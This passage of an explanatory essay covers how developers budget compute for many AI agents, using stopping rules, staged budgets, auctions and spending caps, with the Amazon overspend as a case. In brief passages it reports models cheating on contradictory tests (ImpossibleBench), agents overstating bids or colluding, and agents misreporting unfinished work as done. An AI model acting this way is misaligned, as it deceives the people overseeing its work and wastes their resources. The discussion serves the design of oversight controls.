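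The 124-fold figure depends heavily on the starting date. If spending rose 124-fold to $600 a day, it started at about $5 a day. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as already showing about $50 a day by April, which makes the rise since then only 12-fold. If the number of experiments rose 1.6-fold in either case and followed a power law in tokens, doubling it would take about 1,200 times as many tokens by the first count and about 40 times as many by the second.

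The two ratios also measure different groups. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, but it reports experiments per "active experimenter". Agents also did useful work that isn't counted as an experiment. For example, several teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix technical problems, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them. On the other hand, OpenAI had much more computing power for experiments than in 2025, so agents may not account for the whole 1.6.

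Neither ratio measures progress. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), comes somewhat closer. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing software that serves models to users. Median spending rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October.

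*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026) adds that agents' working time per researcher grew 11 times, from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, while Epoch AI puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The periods and versions differ, and October's research can't have improved models that came out earlier, so the gap doesn't measure what agents added. But progress plainly didn't speed up by anything like 11 times. METR (2026) also finds it hard to tell how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because most benchmarks of such work have no human score for comparison.

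Measuring token use can encourage people to waste tokens. Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of token use after employees gamed it, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months, and an executive there saw no clear link between token use and more useful features.

### Five months over budget

An Amazon team used Claude to match author details with product listings. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* puts the bill at $1.8 million, or 860% over budget, and reports that nobody noticed for about five months. The deployment failed, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*. The Financial Times broke the story on 30 July 2026, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* notes.

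If the total spent was $1.8 million, the budget was about $190,000. At a steady rate of spending, it would have run out after about 16 days, and a hard cap would have saved the other $1.6 million.

Two other projects overspent by $541,000 and $134,000. Even the smaller overrun took more than two weeks to catch, TechSpot reports. Senior engineers said such mistakes used to be "trivially cheap" in conventional software. When a program uses a model, the cost depends on how often it calls the model, so too many calls can run up a large bill without crashing the program.

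Amazon called these small, isolated examples, and they are for a company of its size. They also provide little evidence about coordination. TechRadar's *Scaling smart* uses the $1.8 million job to illustrate the token costs of multi-agent systems, but nothing in the reports suggests that agents were communicating with one another. The case is evidence of missing spending controls, and a large group of agents needs such controls at least as much.

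### What the next block of tokens is worth

A cap prevents a runaway bill, but the developer still has to decide how large the budget should be. The economic rule is to continue as long as the expected gain from the next unit of compute exceeds what that unit would be worth elsewhere. Tokens already used shouldn't affect the decision, because stopping won't recover them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer buys tokens for the seat search in blocks of 10 million, at $100 a block. Each block brings 60% of the gain of the one before. A block would be worth $300 if agents used it to test refunds instead.

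| Block | Expected gain | Worth elsewhere | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $300 | Yes |
| 2 | $1,200 | $300 | Yes |
| 3 | $720 | $300 | Yes |
| 4 | $432 | $300 | Yes |
| 5 | $259 | $300 | No |
| 6 | $156 | $300 | No |
| 7 | $93 | $300 | No |

The developer should stop after four blocks. A developer who compared each gain only with the $100 price would buy two more, gaining $415 on the seat search but giving up refund testing worth $600. Refund testing will also have diminishing returns, so the best division is the one where another block would be worth about the same in either job.

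Compute usually has another use. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the number of chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%. Researchers used about 85% of the freed chips for experiments on other models.

### When progress comes late

The hard part is estimating the expected gain. A developer can assume that the next block will do about as well as the last few, which works when returns fall smoothly, as in the table, but fails when progress comes late and all at once. For example, the team of four that shrank a digit-recognition program trailed agents working separately for about an hour, then finished far ahead of them. A developer who compared scores after half an hour would have stopped the team.

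An agent might propose a completely new method for the seat search that needs five blocks and makes the search no faster until the last one. Only one such idea in five is sound, and a sound one is worth $6,000, so the expected gain is $1,200. The five blocks are worth $1,500 elsewhere, so the developer should turn the proposal down.

Now add a review after the first block. For $50, a checker tries a small prototype on a single train. Sound ideas pass 90% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time, so 34% of ideas pass:

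0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

An idea that passes has a 53% chance of being sound (0.18/0.34). Its expected gain is then about $3,200, for four more blocks worth $1,200 elsewhere, and the developer should continue. An idea that fails has a 3% chance, and the developer should stop. On average the project now gains $1,080 and uses $758 of compute, including the review:

300 + 50 + 0.34 × 1,200 = 758

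The review turns an average loss of $300 per project into an average gain of $322, but it also cancels one in ten sound ideas.

A progress review works only if it tests something that should be true by that point, such as whether the method finds the right seats on one train. Asking the agents is not much use, since some declare unfinished work optimal and others promise progress and then quit. People already step in during many long tasks, including over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents at OpenAI succeeded.

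Staged budgets also help when many attempts compete. In a method called successive halving, the developer might give 16 attempts one block each, keep the best eight, double each one's total budget, and repeat until one attempt has had 16 blocks. That takes 48 blocks instead of the 256 needed to run every attempt to the end. This method, again, can drop an attempt that starts slowly but would have finished well. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) therefore ran several versions side by side, some of which gave each attempt much longer before the first cut. It reported large savings in compute when tuning machine-learning models, where a half-trained model's score is a good guide to its final score. A half-built refund system may be a much weaker guide to how well the finished one will work.

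### Who gets the next block?

With 100 agents, someone has to apply the rule to all of them at once. The simplest way is to give each agent a fixed quota. Many companies now ration their staff's AI use this way. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* describes firms that limit use and plead with workers to choose weaker models, including one whose AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. A quota caps total spending, but it gives an agent polishing a menu as many tokens as one repairing payments.

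A central allocator can do better if it knows what each agent needs. On the ticket program, the allocator would be the planner, which would have to read and judge 99 requests. Smith's contract net, described in 1980, spreads out some of that work. A manager announces a task, idle machines reply with what they can offer, and the manager awards the task to the most suitable machine. The replies are called bids, but they describe abilities and needn't involve money.

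*A Futures Market in Computer Time* (Ivan Sutherland, 1968) describes an auction in which users of a computer at Harvard bid for time on it in an artificial currency called yen. More important projects got more yen. A bid tied up a user's yen until the time they had bid for had passed, and then they could use the yen again. Users therefore couldn't save up yen, and they didn't have to rush to spend an allowance at the end of the month.

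Miller and Drexler extended the idea to programs in their 1988 papers on "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs pay one another for processor time and storage. Spawn, a working system of this kind that Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues described in 1992, auctioned time on idle workstations to programs that ran simulations. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. If an hour is worth 8 to a program and the next bid is 5, the program pays 5 whether it bids 6, 8 or 100, so it has no reason to bid anything except what the hour is worth to it.

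Suppose the ticket program has two blocks of tokens left and three agents want one each. A block is worth $900 to the payments agent, $500 to the refunds agent and $100 to the seat-map agent. Equal quotas would give each agent two thirds of a block. In an auction where the winners pay the highest losing bid, the payments and refunds agents each get a block for $100. If an urgent security repair worth $700 arrives before the sale closes, the second block goes to the repair instead of the refunds agent, and the price rises to $500.

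Every agent can see from the price what a block is worth to whoever would get it next, which is the figure in the "worth elsewhere" column. An agent can then apply the stopping rule without knowing anything about the other jobs. A quota doesn't provide this figure, only a limit on how much the agent may use.

To estimate what its agents are worth, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, iXBT reports. Respondents didn't actually have to give anything up, so their answers are much weaker evidence than bids that people have to pay.

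### When the bids mislead

A price set by auction is only as accurate as the bids. An agent can overstate the value of its task because it was told to finish the task, or because it is optimistic. Suppose ten tasks are each worth $500, and the agents' estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the ten estimates averages about $654, so the auction tends to pick the agent that overestimates most. If the agents are copies of one model and share an optimistic bias, all the bids are too high and nothing in the auction reveals it.

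Agents can also hoard. An agent that expects a busy afternoon may buy hours on the test machine in the morning and leave it idle, unless unused hours go back on sale. Agents can collude too. If the refunds and seat-map agents agree to bid $1, the price falls to $1 and no longer reflects what a block is worth. Copies of one model may be able to do this without communicating, as Anthropic's pricing game suggested.

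Prices also have the same weakness as the miner's bonus, because a price influences an agent only if its instructions or training make it try to get the most from a limited budget. In Rauba and colleagues' terms, a price is a transfer rule, which rewards or penalises whoever acts, while a token cap is a decision rule, which limits what can happen.

Research on markets for language-model agents is still young. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving agents equal amounts of a virtual currency to bid for scarce resources, but doesn't test the idea. *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) trained agents to bid for the right to send a message, and reports good scores on reasoning benchmarks with comparatively few tokens. Its market covered only messages among a small team, which is much smaller and narrower than an economy of thousands of agents.

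*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, simulated customers' agents choosing among offers from businesses' agents. All the models tested tended to take the first offer, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. If a planner chose its workers that way, the quickest bidder would usually get the tokens. Opening sealed bids together, or letting ordinary software pick the winner, would remove that advantage.

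### Paying for results

None of these methods detects bad work. An agent can buy tokens at a fair price and still write refund code that doesn't issue refunds, so the developer also has to make further spending depend on results.

One check is an acceptance test that the agents can't see. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also made tasks without such contradictions harder. Letting models read the tests but not change them was a compromise.

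Hidden tests become less reliable if agents can submit work repeatedly. Suppose 100 equally good versions are scored on the same test, and chance moves each score by about two points. The best score will be about five points too high on average. A developer should therefore keep a second set of tests and use it only once, at the end.

Review helps with faults that no test covers, if the reviewer has some way to check the work. Compulsory revisions did not improve the laptop reports that Agachan and colleagues studied, which were already accurate. A reviewer on the ticket program should at least be able to run it, and the reviewer's budget shouldn't depend on whether it approves the work.

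Limits on spawning matter because growth compounds. If every agent may start five others, one agent becomes 156 after three generations and 3,906 after five. Retries multiply in the same way. If each of three layers tries a failing request three times, the bottom layer runs it 27 times. Giving each agent its own quota makes the problem worse, since an agent with 10 million tokens can start five helpers with the same quota and control 60 million. In Spawn, a program had to fund the programs it started from its own money, which limited the total that it and all its descendants could spend.

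*Scaling smart* recommends independent verifiers, token caps, time limits, retry budgets and limits on hand-offs, but reports no tests of them. The evidence for these and the other controls varies widely.

| Control | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hidden acceptance tests | Tested on coding agents |
| Independent review | Tested, with mixed results |
| Staged budgets | Tested on tuning models; only advised for groups of agents |
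| Auctions of compute | Tested on people and ordinary programs; small tests of message auctions with language models |
| Caps on tokens, spawning and retries | Advised, and supported by cases such as Amazon's |
| A named owner for each decision | Advised |

OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* reports that Amazon's engineers are now building automated guardrails. These should catch another job that overspends by $12,000 a day, but they may miss one that spends little and achieves nothing. McEntire's pipeline did that, according to one of his accounts.

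Someone therefore has to be responsible for deciding whether to continue. For the seat search, that could be one engineer who gets a warning when half the tokens are gone and a second warning if the prototype hasn't passed its test by Thursday. The engineer can continue, but has to write down what the next block of spending is supposed to achieve.
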